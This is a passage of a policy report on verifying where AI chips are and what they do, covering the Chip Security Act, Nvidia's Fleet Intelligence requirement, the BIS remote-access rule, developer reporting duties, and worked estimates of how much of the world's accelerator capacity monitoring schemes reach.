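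The research group UnemploymentLabs found patterns associated with Blackwell chips in the weights of DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3.1 and other Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using*. Before training, software fills a model with pseudo-random weights, dividing the job among the chip's SMs. The resulting pattern depends on the number of SMs, which is 132 on a Hopper chip and 148 or 152 on a Blackwell. The patterns don't reveal where the chips were or how the developers got access to them, so establishing location requires other evidence.

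Smuggling is one explanation and renting chips abroad is another. Tom's Hardware believes that such renting is not currently illegal for Chinese companies, although the Commerce Department's November rule requires a licence for chips going to some of the data centers that serve them. If every Blackwell chip had responded from a permitted site, the verifier could infer that the developers had probably rented theirs, but could not tell which cloud company they had rented from.

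Identifying who is renting a chip requires the cloud company's records. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of how much computing capacity each customer receives, which they rate as moderately effective and relatively intrusive. They also suggest comparing a customer's declared use with its known line of business, but rate this check's effectiveness as low. A shell company can rent chips as well as buy them, so an auditor would also have to trace who owns the customer.

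## Who must report under existing and proposed rules

Congress is close to passing a law that would require checks on where exported AI chips end up. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026. By November, the Senate's version of the annual defense bill included it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

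Eastland reports that on 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval the act needed to be included in the final defense bill. The act was not yet law because Congress still had to pass the bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so this one was likely to pass. The negotiators had not published the final text, but people familiar with it told Eastland that it had changed little.

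### The Chip Security Act

The best guide to the act's content is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, the version Huizenga (2026) put forward in June. It would first require the Secretary of Commerce to assess which mechanisms can detect diversion, what they cost and which to recommend. The Secretary would have to report to Congress within 210 days of enactment, propose regulations within 270 days and issue a final rule within a year. If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the report would be due in late July 2027 and the final rule at the end of that year.

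The rule would apply to advanced chips designed or marketed for data centers, and to servers containing them, when someone exports, re-exports or transfers them within a foreign country. Read literally, it would cover a chip already installed in Singapore only if the chip moved or changed hands again. It would not cover chips in the United States, so a developer training a model in Texas would have nothing to report, however large the training run.

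It is less clear who would have to comply. Commerce would have to ask the public to help define the "categories of persons subject to this requirement". Companies that only manufacture chips, such as TSMC, are exempt. The requirement could still cover the chip's designer, its exporter and the foreign data center.

A "chip security mechanism" need not be on the chip at all. The amendment accepts any of these:

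- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another company that the Secretary considers reliable
- timed answers from the chip to a trusted landmark server
- anything else that the Secretary finds can show, with significant confidence, that the chip has not gone to a country of concern

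"Attestation" here means a company's statement about its own inventory, not a signature from a chip. A US cloud company with a data center in Malaysia could apparently comply by periodically declaring that it still controls its chips, without collecting any telemetry. A foreign neocloud would have more difficulty complying this way, because the amendment ties this option to continuous control by a US-headquartered company.

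The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would have required anyone with an export licence to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. The 2026 version instead lets Commerce decide whether to require reports. Commerce could require a report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of countries of concern, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs.

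The new trigger is better suited to catching smuggling, if Commerce uses it. An exporter gets no credible information from a chip behind a firewall, but the chip does fail the check. But a chip that goes to the wrong company in Malaysia has not reached a country of concern, so the duty to report it under the 2025 draft would disappear.

The 2025 draft also shows that legislators had thought about checking what chips do. In this marked-up copy, the subjects for a later Commerce study include "workload verification methods", apparently as words to delete, and the 2026 version doesn't mention them. Commerce would still have to consider improved mechanisms within two years and could require them up to two years after that, but the stated aims all concern diversion, compliance with export law and US competitiveness.

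The provision most useful to a verifier may be a record-keeping power unrelated to mechanisms. The Secretary could keep a record of covered chips, with the location and current end user of each, and could demand the information from anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security or export. The 2025 draft allowed such demands only on holders of export licences or similar authorisations. A complete record would supply most of the information needed for export control, but the Secretary would not have to keep one.

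Any violation would count as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law allows a civil penalty of $300,000, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. For a shipment of 1,000 H100s at $30,000 each, the maximum would be $60 million. Wilful violators can go to prison for up to 20 years. The Secretary could waive the requirements, with 30 days' notice to Congress, if they placed an undue burden on US competitiveness and other export powers had not solved the problem.

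In May 2025 Foster told Reuters that he was planning a bill that would go further, by stopping chips from starting up unless they were properly licensed. If operators had to renew these licences, a chip that never contacted the licensing body would eventually stop working, so smugglers would no longer benefit from keeping chips from reporting. The June amendment to the Chip Security Act, by contrast, states that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a kill switch or physical changes to the chip for location checks. This does not ban kill switches, but it makes the act unlikely to lead to one.

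### Nvidia's requirement for overseas clouds

Without waiting for Congress, Nvidia announced on 30 November that neoclouds outside the United States must use Fleet Intelligence. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes the announcement as saying this is so that they can "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

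Earlier in November, Nvidia had reportedly taken a smaller step by requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol in Fleet Intelligence to become official partners, which get preferred access to chips, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Enrolment was voluntary for everyone else, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer that used the software.

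The November requirement leaves much undefined. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), Nvidia did not say when the requirement starts or how it will check locations in an audit. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia also disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties. "Neocloud" has no fixed legal meaning, so it is unclear whether a telephone company that rents out spare GPUs counts. The figure of more than 100,000 GPUs describes the service's reach on the day of the announcement, before the requirement could have had much effect.

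Nvidia's leverage is commercial, since it can refuse to supply a neocloud that won't enrol. That matters a great deal to a company waiting for the next generation of chips, but very little to one that already has all the chips it wants. The identity check also doesn't work equally well for all chips. A neocloud full of H100s could install the software and still have no cryptographic proof for the auditor.

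Fleet Intelligence might later count as a mechanism under the Chip Security Act. Commerce would have to decide whether its evidence is reliable enough and whether a server run by the chip's own vendor is a trusted landmark.

### The remote-access rule

The Commerce Department's rule has been in force since 19 November 2026. According to BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, the rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Advanced chips need a licence if they are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance" (TPP) to Chinese and other restricted companies.

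TPP measures capacity, not use:

**TPP = peak rate in trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operand**

An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. Its 8-bit rate gives the same result, because the rate doubles and the number of bits halves. Twelve million TPP is about 758 H100s, close to the 750 given in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of peak, a cluster that size would need more than ten years to reach the old US compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so the rule applies to customers far too small to come near it.

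Suppliers and data center operators both have duties, and WilmerHale notes that the duties extend to operators outside the United States. An operator that starts serving restricted companies above the limit after its chips arrive must get a licence itself. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027.

The data that the rule requires from operators are about their customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects suppliers to obtain and keep records of the checks a data center runs on its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns each one. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the doubt before shipping. Most of this information stays with the supplier unless BIS asks for it or somebody applies for a licence.

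One group of transactions does produce regular reports. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States if they meet a monthly reporting requirement. Each report covers:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any other end users
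- the export classification, product name and stock number
- the TPP, quantity and date

National Law Review's list does not include serial numbers. If an inspector later found one of these chips in Shanghai, the report could show that somebody had shipped chips of that model to Malaysia, but not whether that chip was one of them. The reports also cover only shipments, so they would not show that a chip had since been broken, moved or rented to somebody new.

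Two parts of the rule depend on what the chips are doing. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a licence is also required when remote access is used to train or supply models for restricted companies. The rule also exempts computing used exclusively for certain commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop, if someone files a notice with BIS. An operator would have to rely on what the customer says about either use. Chip readings might help to test a recommender claim, but Rahman and Tajdari's classifier only separates training from everything else, so it doesn't distinguish recommender models from other kinds, such as those that write software.

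The threshold also looks easy to avoid. It applies to one data center or to several "linked" ones that share computing resources or workloads. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of three unconnected operators would seem to stay below the threshold at all three, and no operator would have a record of the other two contracts. BIS could add up the contracts only if every operator reported and identified customers in the same way.

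BIS's legal authority is also uncertain. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't define "remote access" and that BIS had earlier supported a separate bill to extend its powers, apparently because it thought it needed one. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) reports BIS's position that renting such computing power to Chinese companies has been illegal since October 2023, when it restricted exports of chips "for an entity" based in China. Many operators had read that phrase as covering only the chips themselves. The AI Overwatch Act, which negotiators agreed to include in the same defense bill, has its own remote access provisions and might settle the question for the future.

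A smaller set of duties covers lawful sales to China. In January 2026 the Federal Register (2026) published BIS's conditions for licensing exports of chips such as the H200. The buyer had to screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and an independent laboratory had to review every shipment before it left the United States. These conditions have little practical effect now because Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 under licence.

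### Duties on developers

Rules based on compute thresholds require AI developers to report. Under the rescinded Executive Order 14110, developers who trained models using more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the federal government about their security measures and safety test results.

The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training, with fast enough internal networking, to report its location and total computing power. That threshold equals about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak, or half as many at 8-bit. Neither reporting duty required readings from the chips, but together they would have let officials compare a developer's declared runs with the clusters large enough to perform them.

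Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. The developer must also document the computation and energy used in training and provide the documents on request. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its guidelines of July 2025 let developers estimate the computation either from the number of chips, how long they ran and their utilization, or from the size of the model and its training data. The regulator therefore receives the developer's estimate without the telemetry that could be used to check it.

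California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. The largest developers must also publish their safety frameworks, and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers use the computation figure to determine whether the law applies to them, but they do not have to report a measured total to the state.

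### Whether any rule covers what chips do

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Who is bound | Chips or models covered | What goes to whom | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act, June 2026 version | Agreed for the defense bill, not yet law | For Commerce to define | Data-center AI chips exported or transferred abroad | Failed checks and tampering to BIS, if Commerce requires it | Export-law penalties |
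| Foster's operating licences | Planned bill | Depends on the text | Chips under export licences | Depends on the text | The chip would not start |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement | Announced, with no start date | Neoclouds outside the US | Nvidia GPUs from Hopper onward | Identity and location to BIS in audits | Not disclosed |
| Remote-access rule | In force | Chip suppliers and data center operators worldwide | Advanced chips in data centers above 12 million TPP for restricted companies | Customer information to suppliers, licence applications to BIS | Export-law penalties and possible loss of supply |
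| Monthly reports under the same rule | In force | Companies using the US-headquarters exemption | Advanced chips going to five countries | Parties, destination, model and quantity to BIS | Loss of the exemption |
| Executive Order 14110 | Rescinded in January 2025 | Developers and owners of very large clusters | Models above 10²⁶ operations, clusters above 10²⁰ per second | Training and safety details, cluster location and capacity to the US government | Penalties under the Defense Production Act |
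| EU AI Act | In force | Developers of general-purpose models | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Notice to the Commission, documents on request | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Frontier developers | Models above 10²⁶ operations | Safety incidents to the state | Up to $1 million per violation for the largest developers |

None of these rules requires a chip to report its activity. China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, don't either. They apply to companies that offer AI services to the public, some of which must file their algorithms with the internet regulator.

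Energy law comes closer. Since 2024 the EU has required data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use once a year. Malaysia may go further. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports as well as their power use, according to The Vanguard USA, though this is not yet a legal duty. With both figures, an official could tell whether a site's declared chips could account for its electricity use, but could not learn anything about individual training runs from annual or monthly totals.

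These are the prominent laws. A government could also obtain chip readings through a contract with a state-owned data center or a condition in an individual licence, and it would not have to publish either. The closest publicly known equivalent to compulsory activity reporting is a by-product of Nvidia's requirement. The requirement's stated purpose is to show where chips are, but a neocloud that installs the standard Fleet Intelligence agent to satisfy a location audit will also send Nvidia its chips' activity readings, unless Nvidia offers a reduced version.

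## Measuring coverage across countries

A reporting duty can bind many companies and still reach few of the world's chips. Coverage is the share of installed accelerator capacity that a monitoring scheme reaches:

**coverage = monitored capacity / installed capacity**

Monitored capacity and installed capacity are both hard to establish. An enrolled chip may have stopped reporting, or may send readings that nobody can check, so monitored capacity depends on how strictly "monitored" is defined. Installed capacity is an estimate because companies rarely disclose how many accelerators they have. Any chip missing from the estimate makes coverage look higher than it is.

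### Counting in H100-equivalents

Simply counting chips would be misleading because some are many times faster than others. Researchers therefore convert them to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would supply the same computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database from a research institute that tracks trends in AI, does this with peak rates for 8-bit arithmetic:

**H100-equivalents = number of chips × chip's peak rate / H100's peak rate**

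Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them provide about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. By Epoch's figures, an Nvidia Blackwell chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, Huawei's Ascend 910C to just under 0.8, and Amazon's Trainium2 to about two thirds.

Suppose a country has 100,000 each of H100s, Blackwells and Trainium2s. Together they have the computing capacity of about 417,000 H100s. A monitoring scheme limited to the H100s would cover a third of the chips but only 24% of that capacity.

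These rates come from specifications, and real performance can differ. Using 8-bit instead of 16-bit rates usually changes the ratio between two chips only slightly.

### Three grades of coverage

A verifier can measure the monitored capacity at three grades, each stricter than the last:

- *Enrolled* chips report to the scheme and have done so recently, for example within the past week.
- *Verified* chips are enrolled, and the verifier can check their reports cryptographically.
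- *Inspected* chips are verified, and an inspector has also found them at the declared site.

A figure for verified coverage should also state what the check proves, which for Nvidia's attestation is only a chip's identity and firmware.

Coverage across countries is the enrolled share of their combined capacity. In a hypothetical example, country A has 10 million H100-equivalents, B has 4 million and C has 3 million. The scheme enrols 60% of the capacity in A, 90% in B and none in C. It therefore covers 6 million plus 3.6 million of the 17 million H100-equivalents, or 56%. Averaging the three percentages would give 50%, which is wrong because it gives C as much weight as A.

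Now suppose that 4 million of the enrolled H100-equivalents in A and 1.8 million in B pass attestation, and that inspectors have checked 1 million of those in A and 0.9 million in B.

| Grade | A | B | C | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 60% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| Verified | 40% | 45% | 0% | 34% |
| Inspected | 10% | 23% | 0% | 11% |

An official could truthfully quote 56%, 34% or 11% for the same scheme.

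C's stock is also the hardest to estimate, because no chips there report telemetry. If C had 6 million H100-equivalents instead of 3 million, overall enrolled coverage would be 48%, even though the scheme monitored the same chips.

### Which country a chip belongs to

The percentages above are based on the country where each chip is located. A government could also count chips by the country where their owner or user is based.

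Suppose a cloud company based in A owns 2 million of the enrolled H100-equivalents in B, and rents 1.5 million of them to companies based in C. All other chips have owners and users in the country where they stand. Enrolled coverage, in millions of H100-equivalents, then looks like this:

| Country | By location | By owner | By user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 of 10 (60%) | 8.0 of 12 (67%) | 6.0 of 10 (60%) |
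| B | 3.6 of 4 (90%) | 1.6 of 2 (80%) | 2.1 of 2.5 (84%) |
| C | 0 of 3 (0%) | 0 of 3 (0%) | 1.5 of 4.5 (33%) |
| All | 9.6 of 17 (56%) | 9.6 of 17 (56%) | 9.6 of 17 (56%) |

Assigning chips by user raises country C's coverage from 0% to 33%, although no chip on its territory reports. The overall figure doesn't change because each chip still counts once.

Location is the right basis for finding diverted chips and planning inspections, since an inspector needs permission to enter a country. Where the owner is based matters to a government that wants to regulate its own companies' chips abroad, and where the user is based matters for the US remote-access rule.

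### The world's stock by chip designer

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data puts cumulative sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents, more than 10 million of them sold in 2025. *How to Catch a GPU* cites Epoch's total as 20.2 million chips, but the components of that total match Epoch's figures in H100-equivalents.

Most of the estimates start from revenue. Nvidia reports its quarterly revenue from AI computing hardware, but not how many chips it sells. Epoch uses the company's comments to investors to split the revenue among chip generations, then divides each part by an estimated price per chip. The resulting count depends heavily on that price. Epoch's estimate of $126 billion in Hopper revenue implies 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000.

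Epoch AI's estimates can be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China through October 2025. Epoch's model estimates 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs. Huang's figures come to about 11.5 million H100-equivalents and Epoch's to about 10.7 million, a difference of 7%.

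Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it buys, so Epoch estimates the number from the revenue of Broadcom, which oversees their production. It infers that Google spent about $12 billion on TPUs in 2025. That would buy a million TPUv7s at $12,000 each or 2.9 million v6es at $4,100 each, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed mix of the two.

Estimates of chip counts from indirect evidence can be far off. In January 2026, Epoch estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2s, based partly on what it knew about two large data centers, but a month later Amazon said it had 1.4 million.

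| Designer | H100-equivalents sold by end of 2025 | Basis | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Over 12 million | More than 60% of the world total | Epoch's model was 7% below Huang's count in October 2025 |
| Google | About 3.8 million | Three quarters of Google's 25% share of the world total | Epoch's ranges are typically about 1.5-fold in either direction |
| Amazon | 1.0 to 1.1 million | 1.4 million Trainium2s and 0.2 to 1 million older chips | About 10% for Trainium2, much more for the older chips |
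| Huawei | About 0.7 million | Analysts' estimates | 0.13 to 0.24 million for 2024, and 0.45 to 0.62 million for 2025 |
| Cambricon | About 0.04 million | Annual report, at 0.26 H100-equivalents per chip | Public specifications conflict |
| AMD | 0.23 million in the last quarter of 2025 alone | Quarterly estimate | AMD rarely separates these chips from its other data-center sales |

Nvidia's share comes from *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch's data, and Google's share comes from Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. The AMD figure comes from Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, whose figures for five designers total 4.5 million H100-equivalents in that quarter.

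An Nvidia tool can't monitor Google's, Amazon's or Huawei's chips, which together make up about 5.5 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world total.

The estimates for China are among the least certain. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output range from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 805,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). Epoch AI estimates about 800,000 and suggests that the department may have counted only chips made entirely in China, leaving out those Huawei made with imported parts. If the department's figure covered all of Huawei's output, Huawei would have added at most about 0.15 million H100-equivalents that year instead of 0.53 million. Output in China may also be growing quickly. Cambricon, a smaller Beijing designer, sold about 110,000 of its main AI chip in 2025 and reportedly aimed to sell 500,000 AI chips in 2026.

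### What the sales data miss

Epoch's sales data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other designers it covers, and they don't subtract retired chips. Both omissions probably have little effect because so much of the stock is new. The data also leave out consumer graphics cards and some designers, including Microsoft, Meta, Intel and Cerebras. Epoch thinks the omitted designers account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

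A delivered chip may not be running yet. Early in 2025, CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, took about three months to bring new GPUs into service. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data assumes a delay of about five weeks by the end of the year. At the late-2025 sales rate, five weeks of deliveries come to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Subtracting them would reduce the installed total by about 9%.

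The age of the data matters more, because the figures stop at the end of 2025. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* gives a 90% confidence interval of six to eight months for the doubling time. If that trend continued, the world had about 60 million H100-equivalents by the end of November 2026, with a range of 52 to 72 million. If sales instead stayed at their level in the last quarter of 2025, it had 37 million. A coverage figure for late 2026 could therefore be wrong by more than half just because the installed total is out of date.

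### The world's stock by country

Ownership is the easiest of the three assignments to estimate. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. CoreWeave had about 0.85 million H100-equivalents and xAI about 0.55 million. Together, the seven US companies owned about 15.7 million H100-equivalents, or 78% of the world total.

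*How to Catch a GPU* attributes 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners. These other owners include additional US companies, so the US share is at least 78%. They also include many of the national projects that Nvidia calls "sovereign AI". Sovereign AI made up 15% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025, and Nvidia says the main customers were in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK.

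Users are harder to identify. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the capacity that five leading developers were using in December 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate, million H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
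| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The medians add up to 6.1 million, or 30% of the world's stock. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use, so a list by owner would put almost all of their capacity under cloud companies. Even a developer's country can be ambiguous, as with Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and its parent company in California.

Location is the least well known. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves it out, and notes that large US cloud companies commonly build data centers abroad. Epoch's separate catalogue of large data centers accounts for only 15% of the world's chips, or about 3 million H100-equivalents. Half of that was in four places in the United States:

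- xAI's two data centers around Memphis, Tennessee, with about 0.55 million at the end of 2025
- Amazon's sites in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Madison, Mississippi, with about 0.7 million between them
- Oracle's site for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, with about 0.25 million in September 2025

| Assignment | United States | China | Elsewhere or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| By owner | At least 15.7 million | 1.1 million, without smuggled chips | Up to 3.4 million |
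| By user | At least 6.1 million, counting DeepMind by its parent | Not estimated | Up to 14.1 million |
| By location | At least 1.5 million | Probably most of the 1.1 million, plus smuggled chips | The rest |

These data are not enough to calculate the coverage of chips in Malaysia. Satellite images help find large sites, but *How to Catch a GPU* warns that they may fail to identify data centers below 10 megawatts, which can hold about 10,000 H100s. A government has better sources for its own territory, such as customs and electricity records. Malaysia's plan to make data centers disclose their GPU imports would provide much of the missing data.

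### Smuggled chips

Smuggling makes the country figures less reliable than the world total. Nvidia records revenue from smuggled chips as it does from any other sale, so the world total of 20.2 million includes them, but the country figures count them in the wrong country.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. Its median estimate for official Nvidia sales there since 2022 is 400,000. Adding the smuggled chips raises China's total from 1.1 million to between 1.4 and 2.7 million. If a scheme enrolled every chip China had officially acquired, it would cover 79% of the total at the low estimate of smuggling and 41% at the high one.

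Individual cases account for much smaller amounts. Earlier research cited by Epoch estimated that more than 100,000 A100s and H100s were smuggled in 2024. A *Financial Times* investigation described by Transformer traced $1 billion of Nvidia chips that reached China in three months. At $30,000 each, that would be about 33,000 H100s.

*Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes him as attributing the diversion to "our customers' customers' customer". Nvidia's sales records become less useful with each resale.

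The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, shows why inspection needs its own grade. Epoch cites an allegation that Megaspeed's data centers held tens of thousands fewer chips than it had ordered. According to Tom's Hardware, Huang had said weeks before the hearing that Nvidia had studied the company's deployments and "counted every one". At the hearing, he said Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after it was obstructed when trying to inspect some shipments. He also said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

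### How much Fleet Intelligence reaches

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs but hasn't said which models. That is roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents if they are all H100s, or 250,000 if they are all Blackwells.

| World stock | All H100s | All Blackwells |
|---|---|---|
| 20.2 million (end of 2025) | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| 37 million (November 2026, flat sales) | 0.3% | 0.7% |
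| 60 million (November 2026, trend continued) | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The 20.2 million row overstates coverage because it compares GPUs enrolled by November 2026 with the stock 11 months earlier. Fleet Intelligence therefore probably reached well under 1% of the world's capacity. "More than 100,000" is only a minimum, but even 200,000 Blackwells would be less than 1.5% of the lower November total. In May, Nvidia said the software drew on experience with hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud service, which is more than it now reports for the tool.

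The figure doesn't show how coverage varies between countries. All 100,000 GPUs could be in the United States, or half could be in Southeast Asia. The figure also doesn't separate verified chips from the rest.

The enrolled chips are also not a representative sample of the others, because most operators could choose whether to enrol and a smuggler would be especially likely to decline. Finding no diverted chips among 100,000 enrolled chips would be weak evidence about the millions outside the service.

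The new requirement for neoclouds outside the United States should increase enrolment, but its reach is limited. In 2025, owners outside China, excluding the seven large US companies, held 3.4 million H100-equivalents, or 17% of the world's stock. The requirement would cover less than that, because this group includes other US companies and buyers of smuggled chips, who have strong reasons not to enrol. Even if Nvidia persuaded every owner of its chips to enrol, coverage would reach only about two thirds of the world's capacity, which is Nvidia's share.

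### Older chips and replacement

Verified coverage is lower still because Fleet Intelligence can't attest Hopper chips. If the 100,000 enrolled GPUs had the same mix as Huang's sales figures, with four Hoppers for every three Blackwells, about 57,000 would be Hoppers and 43,000 Blackwells. Together they would supply about 164,000 H100-equivalents, but only the 107,000 from Blackwells could be verified. Counting only verified chips would reduce coverage by about a third. A100s and older models can't enrol at all, which reduces coverage at every grade.

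Newer chips are changing this quickly. Adding two months of sales to Huang's October figures puts the total for Nvidia chips outside China at about 13.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Hoppers made up 4 million of these, or 30%. By January 2026, one Blackwell model, the B300, brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. If almost every chip sold since then was a Blackwell or newer, Hopper's share would have fallen to 16% by the end of November 2026 with flat sales, or to 10% with sales on trend, even with no Hoppers retired.

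The Hoppers will take longer to go out of use. Epoch AI thinks AI chips typically last three to six years, so an H100 sold in late 2025 might run until 2031. Four million Hoppers are enough for 40 clusters of 100,000, each able to perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month. If Nvidia can extend attestation to Hopper through software, doing so would raise verified coverage much sooner than waiting for operators to replace the chips.

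Coverage also depends on what operators do with the old chips. In the invented example, suppose operators in A replace 2 million enrolled Hoppers that can't pass attestation with 2 million enrolled Blackwells that can. The new chips supply 5 million H100-equivalents, so verified coverage in A rises from 40% to 69%. If the operators scrap the Hoppers, verified coverage across all three countries rises from 34% to 54%. If they sell the Hoppers to companies in C that don't report, that coverage rises only to 49%, and C's unmonitored stock grows from 3 million to 5 million H100-equivalents.

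## How much coverage monitoring needs

The coverage a scheme needs depends on what it has to prevent. To rule out a forbidden training run, a verifier must leave fewer chips unmonitored than the run would need. Ruling out a small run therefore requires much higher coverage than ruling out a large one.

### From a forbidden run to a percentage

Suppose an agreement prohibits training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40% of peak, such a run takes about 70 million H100-hours. Ninety days contain 2,160 hours, so a developer who wanted to finish in that time would need about 32,500 H100s. If unmonitored chips anywhere in the world could work together, their total would have to stay below that number:

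**required coverage = 1 − (chips the run needs / world stock)**

The world had about 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 32,500 is 0.16% of that, so coverage would have to exceed 99.8%. The table also uses 60 million, the higher estimate for November 2026.

| Limit (FLOP) | Duration | Achieved share of peak | H100s needed | Coverage needed, stock of 20.2 million | Coverage needed, stock of 60 million |
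|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 90 days | 40% | 32,500 | 99.84% | 99.95% |
| 10²⁶ | 30 days | 40% | 97,500 | 99.52% | 99.84% |
| 10²⁶ | 1 year | 40% | 8,000 | 99.96% | 99.99% |
| 10²⁶ | 90 days | 20% | 65,000 | 99.68% | 99.89% |
| 10²⁷ | 90 days | 40% | 325,000 | 98.4% | 99.5% |
| 10²⁵ | 90 days | 40% | 3,250 | 99.98% | 99.995% |
| 10²⁴ | 90 days | 40% | 325 | 99.998% | 99.9995% |

*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set a limit on training computation. These limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, so a verifier enforcing the loosest limit could tolerate missing a thousand times as many chips as one enforcing the strictest.

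The required percentage also rises as the stock grows. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the stock grew at that rate, the share a verifier could safely miss would fall from 0.16% to 0.06% after one year and 0.03% after two.

Smuggled chips alone would exceed this margin. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total. A scheme that monitored every chip in the world except these would have 96.7% coverage, and the unmonitored chips would be enough for 20 of the 90-day runs at once.

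### The largest unmonitored group

These percentages assume that any unmonitored chip can join any other in a training run. In practice, chips that train the same model usually need fast links between them, so a thousand small groups are much less useful than one large group.

A scheme with higher coverage can easily be less secure if the chips it misses are concentrated in one place. Suppose a scheme misses 1% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents, or 202,000. In a single data center, those chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks. If they were split among 2,020 unconnected sites with 100 chips each, every site would need about 80 years to do the same. If another scheme missed only 0.1%, but all 20,200 of those chips were in one building, they could finish in 145 days.

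A verifier therefore needs to know the size of the largest unmonitored group of chips that can work together. To rule out the 90-day run, that group must be smaller than 32,500 H100-equivalents, whatever percentage of chips is monitored globally.

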